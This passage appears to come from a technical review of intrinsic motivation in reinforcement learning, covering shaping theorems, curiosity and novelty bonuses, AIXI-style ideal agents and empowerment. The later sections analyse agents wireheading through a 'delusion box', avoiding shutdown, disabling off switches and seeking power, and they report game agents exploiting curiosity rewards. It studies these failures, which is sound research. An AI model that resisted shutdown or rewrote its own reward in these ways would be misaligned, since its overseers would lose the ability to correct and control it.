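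Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The bonus could still change the optimal policy in tasks that end. Suppose the agent's working day in the example lasts ten steps. On the last step, work gives a reward of 1, but going to the screen gives 1.8, and the day ends before the agent has to give any of it back. The optimal policy is now to work for nine steps and finish at the screen. Marek Grześ fixed this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, so that going to the screen on the last step earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.

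Forbes and colleagues developed potential-based intrinsic motivation, a method for converting most existing curiosity bonuses. It gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the earlier bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting. Suppose an episode has three steps, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent earns a curiosity bonus of 2 on each of the first two steps. On the last step it gets no bonus and a penalty of 2/0.81 + 2/0.9, or about 4.69. Discounted to the first step, the bonuses are worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, and the penalty is worth 0.81 × 4.69, which is also 3.8.

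The agent can't gain by chasing the bonus at any point, because later deductions will cancel any bonus it earns from now on, and its actions can't change the deductions still to come for earlier bonuses. This argument requires that the size of a bonus not depend on what the agent does afterwards. Forbes and colleagues note that most empowerment bonuses fail this condition, because they score a state partly by the agent's future actions. A designer who could calculate a fixed empowerment score for each state could still use it as φ in the original theorem. The agent would then receive a reward for gaining control but lose it over time through penalties if it kept that control, so the bonus would give it no lasting reason to seek power.

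Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in DoorKey, a small simulated maze where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. They added a novelty bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a position in the same episode. In their hardest setting, α was 0.025 and γ was 0.995. One step of delay near the goal then reduces the return by 0.005, while a fourth visit to a square adds 0.00625, so the agent gains by delaying. Agents trained with this plain bonus took 62 steps on average to finish, while agents trained with no bonus almost never reached the goal within the limit of 640 steps.

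The converted bonuses had mixed results. When each bonus was cancelled one step later, the agent finished in about 36 steps. When all the bonuses were cancelled at the end, it took about 51 steps in a version that also subtracted the average bonus, and it failed to learn the task without that adjustment. All these versions have the same optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a large penalty at the end can at first teach the agent that the later parts of the maze, where the goal is, are bad. They deliberately delay the cancellation because an agent that soon learns that the bonus adds nothing in the long run will stop using it to explore.

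A simpler option is to reduce the bonus's weight to zero during training, which restores the original optimum by removing the bonus. Another is to adjust the weight automatically, as the constrained method EIPO does. Forbes and colleagues object that tuning the weight alone doesn't generally guarantee an unchanged optimum.

### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes both where the agent is and everything it has observed so far. A policy is then a learning algorithm, since it determines what the agent does after every possible history. The best such algorithm explores the optimal amount, given which environments the agent is likely to face.

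Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing, and each trip between the two subtracts 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Going to the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600, so the caterpillar should check the bush. But many standard learning algorithms choose as if they will never learn anything new. They compare staying on the weed, worth 420, with moving to the bush for good, worth 280 on average, so the caterpillar never leaves the weed. A curiosity bonus can compensate for this mistake.

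Lidayan and colleagues use this to split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of information is how much more the best algorithm can expect to earn from its current position because of what it has learned since the start. The value of opportunity is what it could expect to earn from the same position if it had learned nothing. Finding that a section of a maze is empty has value of information, because the agent can now search elsewhere. Being one step from a known goal has value of opportunity. Watching random noise for hours adds to the agent's history but has no value of information, because it won't help the agent earn more.

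Bonuses can go wrong when they track these values badly. Prediction error is a good guide to useful information when the agent can learn from what surprises it, which it can't do in front of the screen. Novelty bonuses can fail too. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a television with infinitely many channels, each showing something new but useless.

Two theorems cover bonuses of the form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h and h′ are the agent's histories before and after a step. The first is about choosing a learning algorithm. If the bonus has this form, the best algorithm under the shaped reward is also best under the true reward in every environment, and no other form provides this guarantee. The proof again relies on cancellation, but it is harder because rewards are now part of the history.

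This matters most in meta-learning, where one system trains another to learn. In the experiment, the learner had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, without knowing which was which. Lidayan and colleagues wanted to discourage needless switching, so they rewarded pulls of whichever machine had paid out first. When they added this reward as a plain bonus, the learner learned to stay with that machine even when it was the bad one. Using the same count of pulls in potential form made training faster and still led to the best strategy.

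The second theorem is closer to the usual case, where one agent learns one task. It requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, such as the number of different levers the agent has tried. It also requires episodes of equal length, or an adjustment when one ends early. Under these conditions, for any margin of error, after some point in training the best policy for the shaped reward is within that margin of the best policy for the task. This is because the potential must eventually almost stop rising, and then no policy can gain much by increasing it. The theorem doesn't establish how soon that happens. It doesn't apply to the television with infinitely many channels if φ counts the images seen, because that count has no limit.

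The levers come from another of their experiments, in which one lever out of 100 gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has tried all 100 gets a bonus of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 on every step, whichever lever it pulls, so the bonus no longer favours any action. The agent in the experiment settled on the lever with the reward. An agent given a bonus for the variety of its last ten pulls kept switching away from that lever.

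To convert prediction-error curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts. One is an ordinary potential that uses a fixed model to score how unfamiliar each state is. The other rewards the agent when its predictions on a fixed set of events become more accurate than their previous best. They tested this in a row of eight states, with a random "television" near the start and the only task reward at the far end. An agent with a high enough weight on plain curiosity reliably ended up watching the television and earned almost no task reward. An agent with the converted version found the task reward sooner than one with no bonus and kept returning to it. However, the researchers chose the fixed model by hand so that the half of the row nearest the goal scored as most unfamiliar, which slightly favored the converted version by hinting at where to go.

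Mountain Car better tests whether the theory can help a designer choose a bonus. An underpowered car in a valley has to roll up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley made it explore, but it eventually learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Turning the same distance into a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car was penalized each time it rolled back. Lidayan and colleagues then used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far. Rolling back carries no penalty under this measure, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner.

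Lidayan and colleagues criticise the other extension for cancelling every bonus at the end of an episode, since what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. That is a reasonable objection to using the extension for information gain, but it matters less for the DoorKey bonus, which counts visits afresh in every episode.

### When a different reward helps the designer

So far the ideal has been a bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg instead asked which reward a designer should give an agent so that the agent does best by the designer's own standard. This is the optimal reward problem. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) defines the optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest expected score on that standard when a given agent learns from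 it in a given range of environments. The designer's own reward is always among the candidates, so the best candidate can't do worse, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does better.

Their first experiment used a grid with two boxes. The agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions and counted how much food each agent ate. The best one gave a high reward for eating, but it also ranked being hungry with a box half open above other hungry states. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they were ready when the food arrived. They ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward for eating alone. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes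 even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that internal rewards help because they make up for an agent's limits. They built a simulated bird that hunts worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes had to look eight steps ahead to reach a worm. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. At intermediate planning depths this helped a great deal, because a bird that couldn't foresee a worm searched systematically instead of at random. A bird with no foresight gained nothing, since it ignored rewards. At depths of eight or more, the bird already behaved optimally, so no extra reward could help.

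The effect was larger when the bird could plan as far as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it reached it or remember which corridors it had just checked:

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 0.01 |
| Moving at random | 6 |
| Best reward found | about 75 |
| Able to remember where it has looked | about 115 |

The best reward gave trying neglected actions almost seven times the weight of eating. Yet the bird with this reward caught thousands of times more worms than the bird rewarded only for eating them.

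A standard potential-based bonus wouldn't have helped this bird. The bird already planned optimally, but with a faulty model of the world, and the shaping theorem implies that a bonus based on the states in that model would have left its best plan unchanged. This guarantee makes shaping safe, but it also means shaping can't help an agent that optimises fully and misunderstands its situation. The designer had to change this bird's objective instead. The change had to be permanent because new worms kept appearing in unknown places, and the best bird never stopped exploring.

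A drive to avoid what the agent can't predict can also help. In another of Sorg and colleagues' environments, the bird couldn't tell two positions in a dark room apart and kept going in and out of the room. The best reward included a small bonus for unfamiliar actions and a large penalty for places where the bird's predictions stayed wrong. Prediction-error curiosity would have drawn the bird inside, but with this reward it learned to walk around the room and did almost as well as the best bird that avoided it.

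Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage of a different reward disappears as agents become less limited. Their planning experiment fits this, though it used only one small environment. If they are right, a fixed drive gets harder to justify as an agent improves. They didn't test this, but the weights that suited the forgetful bird would probably hurt a bird with a good memory, because it could use its better planning to find more variety and eat less.

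One solution is to keep adjusting the drive. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that improves the reward function during the agent's life. Zheng and colleagues later developed a similar method for agents that learn a policy directly. The policy learns from the task reward plus an intrinsic reward, while the intrinsic reward is adjusted to raise the task reward. In most of the 15 Atari games tested, agents with these learned bonuses did better than agents trained on the game score alone. Because the task reward shapes the drive throughout training, the drive is much less likely to conflict with the task than one the designer fixes in advance.

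### From reward to learned goal

The shaping theorems cover only optimal policies, but a designer who trains a neural network gets whatever policy the training produces, and the network may not be pursuing the reward at all. Alex Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action, which doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have reward as a goal or even represent it.

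The basic update rule in Zheng and colleagues' paper shows why. After the agent takes action a in state s, training changes the network's parameters θ by

step size × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the same action more likely in that state, and G is the total reward that followed. A curiosity bonus affects the network only by changing G. Training makes actions more likely when a lot of reward follows them, but the rule doesn't specify that the network should value the bonus.

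The learned policy can therefore differ from the optimal one, whether or not the bonus changes which policy is optimal. With a plain bonus and a weight of 0.6, watching the screen forever is worth 12 and is optimal, but an agent that never goes next door during training never gets the bonus and may go on working. With the potential-based bonus, working is optimal, but an agent that stops training too early might still have a habit of visiting the screen, because the 1.8 comes first and the deductions come later. Such gaps can be large. In the DoorKey results, agents with the same optimal policy ranged from finishing in about 36 steps to hardly ever finishing.

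Even an agent that learns to watch the screen may not have learned to seek surprise. It could have learned to approach flickering lights, or to turn left on leaving the room. These tendencies would all produce the same behavior during training, but different behavior in a new building.

Turner's argument applies less to an agent that calculates its reward while it plans. The actor in LeCun's design searches for actions with low predicted cost, so it does optimise the cost formula, as far as its search and world model allow. A theorem about optimal policies is therefore a better guide to a drive that a planner uses than to one that only shaped a network's training. For a trained network, the theorem is mostly useful for predicting which behaviour further training would favour.

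The theorems also imply that an agent optimal for the task alone can act identically to one optimal for the task plus a potential-based bonus, so watching them won't reveal which reward either one had. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats this ambiguity as a general problem for methods that infer rewards from behavior, and notes that earlier researchers had reduced it by combining an agent's behavior on several tasks.

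## Theory of ideal agents that seek knowledge or control

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a drive helps less as an agent becomes less limited. Theorists have analyzed the extreme case, an agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build such an agent, but it is a useful test because it doesn't need a drive to make up for poor memory or short-sighted planning.

### A planner that needs no curiosity

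AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an ideal agent. It starts by treating every computable world as possible, meaning every world whose behaviour some program could reproduce. A world whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler worlds get more weight. As observations come in, AIXI adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule and drops the worlds it can rule out. Before each action, it considers every possible sequence of actions and results, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds.

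AIXI has no curiosity reward, but it still explores. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that such a planner explores whenever exploring is part of the plan with the highest expected reward. Its calculation already includes the value of information, so an added curiosity reward would make it gather information even when doing so lowers the original reward it can expect.

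Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it never pays and a 25% chance that it pays from the very first step. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a steady reward of 1 is worth 1. Never trying the risky action is worth 0.5. Trying it once at the start, and going back to the safe one if it fails, is worth

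0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should try it. But suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore never tries again. If the action starts paying at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time.

AIXI can make the same kind of mistake. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a theorem, first proved by Laurent Orseau in 2010, that in some computable environment AIXI permanently falls short of the best achievable value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a "dogmatic" choice of starting weights can keep the agent on one policy for as long as that policy's expected value stays above a small threshold. AIXI explores exactly as much as its beliefs justify, and those beliefs may be poor, so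 a designer who wants a guarantee that holds whatever the agent believed at the start has a reason to add more exploration.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* went further and removed the reward altogether. Its agent's only goal is to explore its world completely, and it needs no teacher. The agent takes no goals from outside, so its drive can't conflict with an assigned task. It shows what an agent would do if it sought only knowledge.

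In the later, more robust version, the agent's utility from an observation e is its information gain:

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Here w is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to possible worlds, and Ent is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four worlds are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. An observation that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so the agent gains 1 bit. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected gain up to some horizon.

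Orseau's first agents used a simpler score, which was higher for observations the agent had thought less likely. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these agents as having "an intrinsic desire for surprise". This works in a world without randomness, because only ignorance can produce surprise. In a random world, it leads to the noisy-TV problem. For example, each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair gives 1 bit of surprise but no information gain. Aslanides ran simplified versions of the agents in a small simulated world with a source of noise. The surprise-seekers stayed with the noise and didn't explore, while the information-seeker explored normally.

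The main convergence result, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, is that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the true value of the policy it follows, so the agent in the two-action example can be right about the safe action and wrong about the other one forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the surprise-seekers are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally only in deterministic environments.

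Even the information-seeker can't settle every question. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can rule it out, and afterwards the agent faces the same question about a later Tuesday.

Some designs combine reward-seeking with knowledge-seeking. Inq, the "inquisitive" agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. At each step, it has some probability of following an exploratory "expedition" instead, in proportion to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this to the way people get distracted by something interesting without seeing how it will help them. If the household robot worked like Inq, the more it expected to learn from an unfamiliar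 drawer, the more likely it would be to explore it, up to the cap, and the value of a tidy room wouldn't affect that probability.

Inq has a built-in drive to explore, which it uses to choose actions and which goes beyond the value of information. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero over time, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has a finite amount to learn. Its designers proved that its expected reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time.

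### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which ideal agents would use a "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. Such a device might seem to make a drive for knowledge easy to cheat.

A reinforcement learning agent would use a box that lets it alter its own observations, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set the reward to 1. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would fake those observations, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. Aslanides simulated a similar choice with a planner that looked six steps ahead.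 It searched for reward normally until a square that would let it modify itself came within range, then went straight there, set its reward to the maximum and ignored everything else.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker wouldn't use the box consistently, because it can learn more by observing the world directly. When it writes its own observations, it learns nothing about the world behind the box and still can't tell apart the many worlds that contain such a box.

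They argue for this but don't fully prove it. The argument assumes a deterministic world and an agent that already knows how that world works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The agent they analyse seeks surprise, so in a random world it might not fake its observations but could still keep watching the noise.

They then allowed the environment to change the agent's code. With a delusion box available, the reinforcement learning agent would behave like an agent that aimed only to survive, since only losing its code could interrupt its reward. The knowledge-seeker would also try to protect its code, so that it could go on choosing informative actions, but survival wouldn't be its only aim, because staying intact isn't enough to learn anything. Similarly, Orseau and his co-authors found that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent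 can therefore have a reason to preserve itself even if it has no task, reward or drive for power.

### Exploring enough to be optimal everywhere

Inq meets strong asymptotic optimality, a standard that AIXI fails. The standard requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the most it could expect from its current position shrink to zero. Cohen and colleagues (2020) study the downside of meeting this standard.

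Their theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action that gives almost the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, an agent that meets the standard will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Suppose the household robot has driven off the top of the stairs ten times, survived, and decided never to do it again. Some computable world matches everything the robot has seen so far, except that an eleventh fall would bring maximum reward forever. To be optimal in every computable world, the robot must do well in that one, so it can't stop at ten. The same reasoning applies after any number of falls, so the robot must try infinitely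 often as long as it keeps having the opportunity. If every fall has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 falls is at most about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunity for it disappears. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacity because a real-world agent that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ability. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm. They grant that the word "incapacity" doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability.

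The theorem covers any event, which might matter more to an owner. For example, such a robot will either burn the house down or become unable to. This is true even if its drive to explore fades, as in Inq, which explores less and less but never stops for good.

The theorem doesn't describe any machine that could be built, because *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments. It also concerns infinite time, so it gives no date by which the accident must happen. But it does undermine asymptotic optimality as a standard. A wrecked robot meets that standard perfectly, because no policy could do better from its position. One of the researchers who proved the theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and so accepted that he might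 be missing out forever. Cohen and colleagues think that, in this light, it looks reasonable for AIXI to give up on exploration.

The agent Mentee uses curiosity differently. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor, who might be a person. In the long run, Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it also did better than the mentor and better than existing asymptotically optimal agents. This works only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters, but it shows that a drive for information can lead an agent to ask for help instead of experimenting.

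### Empowerment and the off switch

Knowledge runs out, but control doesn't. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes. If A is the agent's next few actions and S′ is the state they lead to, then

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions and the resulting state carry about each other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including random ones. Mutual information is also a difference between two entropies:

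I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Kiefer reads the first term as the variety of outcomes and the second as the part of that variety the agent can't control. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, and the first is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of reachable states. A robot that can reach any of 16 places has 4 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach 32 has 5.

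Randomness reduces empowerment. A two-setting switch that does what the robot intends 90% of the time has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable switch. A button that lights one of 16 lamps at random produces 4 bits of variety but gives the robot no control, so its empowerment is zero. An empowerment drive therefore gives a robot no reason to watch the noisy television.

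It does give the robot a reason to stay switched on. Suppose an owner is going away and wants the robot off. The task reward is 1 for every step that the robot is off and 0 for every step that it is on. While it is on, it can reach 16 states. While it is off, it can reach only one, and log₂ 1 = 0. With a weight of β per bit, the total reward per step is

- off: 1 + β × 0 = 1
- on: 0 + β × 4 = 4β

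The robot stays on when β is above 0.25. At β = 0.2, it would earn 0.8 by staying on, so it switches off. At β = 0.3, it would earn 1.2, so it stays on, even though the task reward is unambiguously higher when it is off.

An information-gain reward would only delay the shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, being off forever is worth 10, and waiting one step first is worth 9 plus whatever reward the robot receives during that step. At a weight of 0.5, waiting a step is better only if the robot learns more than 2 bits in that step. The amount it can learn is finite, so it will eventually switch off. At the same weight, the robot rewarded for empowerment receives 2 per step for as long as it stays on.

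The figure of 0 bits depends on how far ahead the designer measures empowerment. If the owner will switch the robot back on tomorrow and the designer measures empowerment over a week, the robot keeps most of its future influence, so being off reduces its empowerment much less. A longer horizon would reduce the loss from a temporary shutdown but not from a permanent one.

### Power as a means

An agent without any empowerment drive may also resist being switched off. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the best-known mathematical argument for this in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their definition of the power of a state s, roughly as

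Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward an agent could get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. By "most" they mean most of the ways of rearranging any given set of rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about which of four states it ends up in, and one of them is being off. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. With 15 alternatives to being off, it would do better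 by staying on in 15 cases out of 16.

This reason for staying on comes from the task, so it disappears when the task doesn't require the robot to be on. The off-switch example can therefore distinguish a robot that values power only as a means from one with a strong enough empowerment drive. If the owner rewards the robot for being off, only the first will switch off.

Thorstad doubts that Turner's theorems tell us much about what real agents will do. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it. For example, Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI would disempower humanity, one must also show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim.

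He also objects to counting rearrangements of rewards. In his example, the off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents do. An agent maximises its own rewards, so how it would behave if the same rewards were attached to different states has little bearing on what it does.

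This seems right about the theorem taken alone. It doesn't show that agents trained on real tasks won't seek power, since real tasks aren't random rearrangements and many reward resources and continued operation. But the case that such agents will seek power has to rest on what those tasks reward, not on a count of possible tasks. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

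### Power as an end

Thorstad's objections have less force against an agent with an empowerment drive. He points to a gap between finding power useful and pursuing it, but that gap closes when the designer writes the pursuit into the reward formula. Part of his optimism also rests on language models understanding that a goal such as curing cancer shouldn't be pursued at any cost. When he asked GPT-4o, a model now well behind the leading ones, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused. But he grants that rewards could go badly wrong if people had to hard-code them as formulas, which is how built-in drives are usually made.

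An empowerment drive would even lead an agent to prefer Dreamland to the house. Suppose Dreamland has 1,024 states and the agent can move to any of them in one step. Its empowerment there is 10 bits, compared with 4 in the house, and does not depend on whether the states are interesting. If neither place earned any task reward, an agent that maximised the total of task reward and weighted empowerment would choose Dreamland at any positive weight. This would be a kind of wireheading, possibly a harmless one, though the agent would still have a reason to protect the computer that ran Dreamland.

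How far a robot would go to increase its empowerment is an open question, and depends on the weight given to empowerment, the robot's abilities and the obstacles it faces. Because empowerment is a logarithm, doubling the number of reachable states adds only one bit. At a weight of 0.3, a robot would gain 0.3 per step by going from 16 reachable states (4 bits) to 32, and another 0.3 by going from 32 to 64. Each doubling is probably harder than the last, and at some point the lost task reward will exceed the gain. But unlike a drive to keep a battery charged, the drive for empowerment has no level at which it is satisfied.

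### Is AIXI already an empowerment-seeker?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a bolder claim, that an ideal agent's power-seeking can be intrinsic even without an obvious empowerment bonus. They start from Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI replaces AIXI's exhaustive search with a forecast of its own behaviour, ζ, and picks the action with the highest value if it goes on acting as forecast. Hayashi and Takahashi extend the rule so that the agent picks the action a with the highest

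Q(a) − λ ln(π*(a)/ζ(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π* is the optimal policy, and setting λ to 0 gives the original agent. Averaged over the optimal policy's actions, the logarithm becomes a standard measure of how far the agent's self-forecast is from the optimal policy. They call this a regularisation term, and write D for its total over the steps ahead. They then derive

variational empowerment = I − D

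where I is the mutual information between actions and future states. As the agent learns, D falls to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI approaches, also maximises empowerment, and that its power-seeking is partly an end in itself.

The equation doesn't support this reading. "Variational" means that the quantity is an approximation, and D is its error. When D falls to zero, the approximation becomes exact, but I doesn't change. Suppose Self-AIXI learns that its best action is to switch itself off. Its self-forecast now matches the optimal policy, so D is zero and its variational empowerment is at the maximum for its situation, which is 0 bits. To seek power, an agent has to move towards states where I is larger, and D includes no reward for doing so.

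The term I isn't quite empowerment in this derivation either. Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could act, but Hayashi and Takahashi take the actions from the optimal policy. If that policy always takes one particular action, I is zero, however many options the agent has. They avoid this by using a softened policy that sometimes takes other actions, but I then measures how varied the policy is, not how many options the agent has.

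The action rule uses the optimal policy, which the agent is still supposed to be looking for. With a positive λ, the rule also lowers the score of any action that the optimal policy favours more than the agent's forecast does, which is the opposite of the effect the paper describes. Its appendix gives λ as positive in one place and negative in another, and only a negative λ would push the agent in the intended direction. The appendix also notes that the term can be the same for every action, for example when the optimal policy is deterministic, and then it has no effect on the choice.

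Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their claim with an agent choosing between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. They say that if both give the same short-term reward, an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeker would choose control. But AIXI plans for the long term, so it would also choose control, again as a means to reward, if it expected the extra options to bring more reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi themselves mention this benefit when they refer to discovering valuable strategies.

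Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that the agent converges to AIXI's policy even with the empowerment term, and AIXI maximises only reward. If so, changing the weight λ doesn't affect the final behaviour, and the drive isn't a second terminal goal by the test of comparing an agent with its drive-free twin. But a real empowerment reward with a fixed weight can fail to converge to AIXI's policy. In the off-switch example, AIXI would switch off, while a robot with a weight of 0.3 would stay on however much it learned. Hayashi and Takahashi allow for a weight that shrinks over time, but that removes the drive in the long run.

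A drive that disappears could still have lasting effects. If the robot disables its off switch in the first week because control still carries a high weight, the switch will still be broken after the weight has fallen to zero. The convergence result can't rule this out, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the state the agent has reached. Hayashi and Takahashi did no experiments, and whether agents rewarded for control behave like this has to be measured.

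## Experiments with curiosity, novelty and satiation rewards

Video games suit experiments on curiosity because the score is a ready-made task reward. Experimenters can reward the agent with the score, leave the score out, or combine it with a built-in drive, and compare the results.

### Curiosity without a task

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari 2600 games, with curiosity as the only reward. A neural network predicted a compressed version of the next screen, and the agent's reward was the size of the error. The researchers also hid from the agent that a game had ended, because this information can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

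Many of the agents scored well anyway. With one way of compressing the screen, curious agents beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. An agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, every broken brick makes the pattern on the screen harder to predict, and losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learned to break bricks and avoid dying, although nobody rewarded it for either. This is a small practical example of Ring and Orseau's argument about ideal knowledge-seekers, that curiosity alone can give an agent a reason to stay in operation.

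These agents had no assigned task to compete with their curiosity, but the results help explain why a curiosity drive can be hard to notice. Game designers tend to put new things where the points are, so an agent that seeks novelty can look like one that seeks points. In Pong the two would behave differently, because scoring a point ends the rally. The curious agent's games kept getting longer after its score had stopped rising, and Burda and colleagues concluded that it was maximising bounces. When they had curious agents control both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game software broke down. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity led to lower scores than random play.

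### The noisy television

The same researchers then gave agents a task: crossing a maze of nine rooms for a reward of 1 at the far end. Agents with only this reward, and so a curiosity weight of zero, never found the goal. Otherwise identical agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time, so the curiosity drive improved performance on the assigned task.

A second experiment added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent couldn't predict the next channel, so it could earn curiosity reward at any time by switching. This was the noisy-TV problem, which until then had been mostly a thought experiment. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents reached the goal consistently.

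So whether the drive does any harm depends on what else is in the maze. The agent, the task and the curiosity formula were the same in both experiments, and a designer who tested only in the first maze would have concluded that the drive was harmless.

### Random network distillation

*Large-Scale Study* found no noisy-TV effect in ordinary games, but *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) did. The second paper proposed a bonus that doesn't depend on predicting what happens next. It uses two neural networks. One has random, fixed weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. Its error is low for familiar screens and high for unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as a measure of novelty. Random network distillation, or RND, avoids rewarding unpredictable events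 as such, because the fixed network always produces the same output for the same screen. However, a television that kept showing new pictures might still attract the agent.

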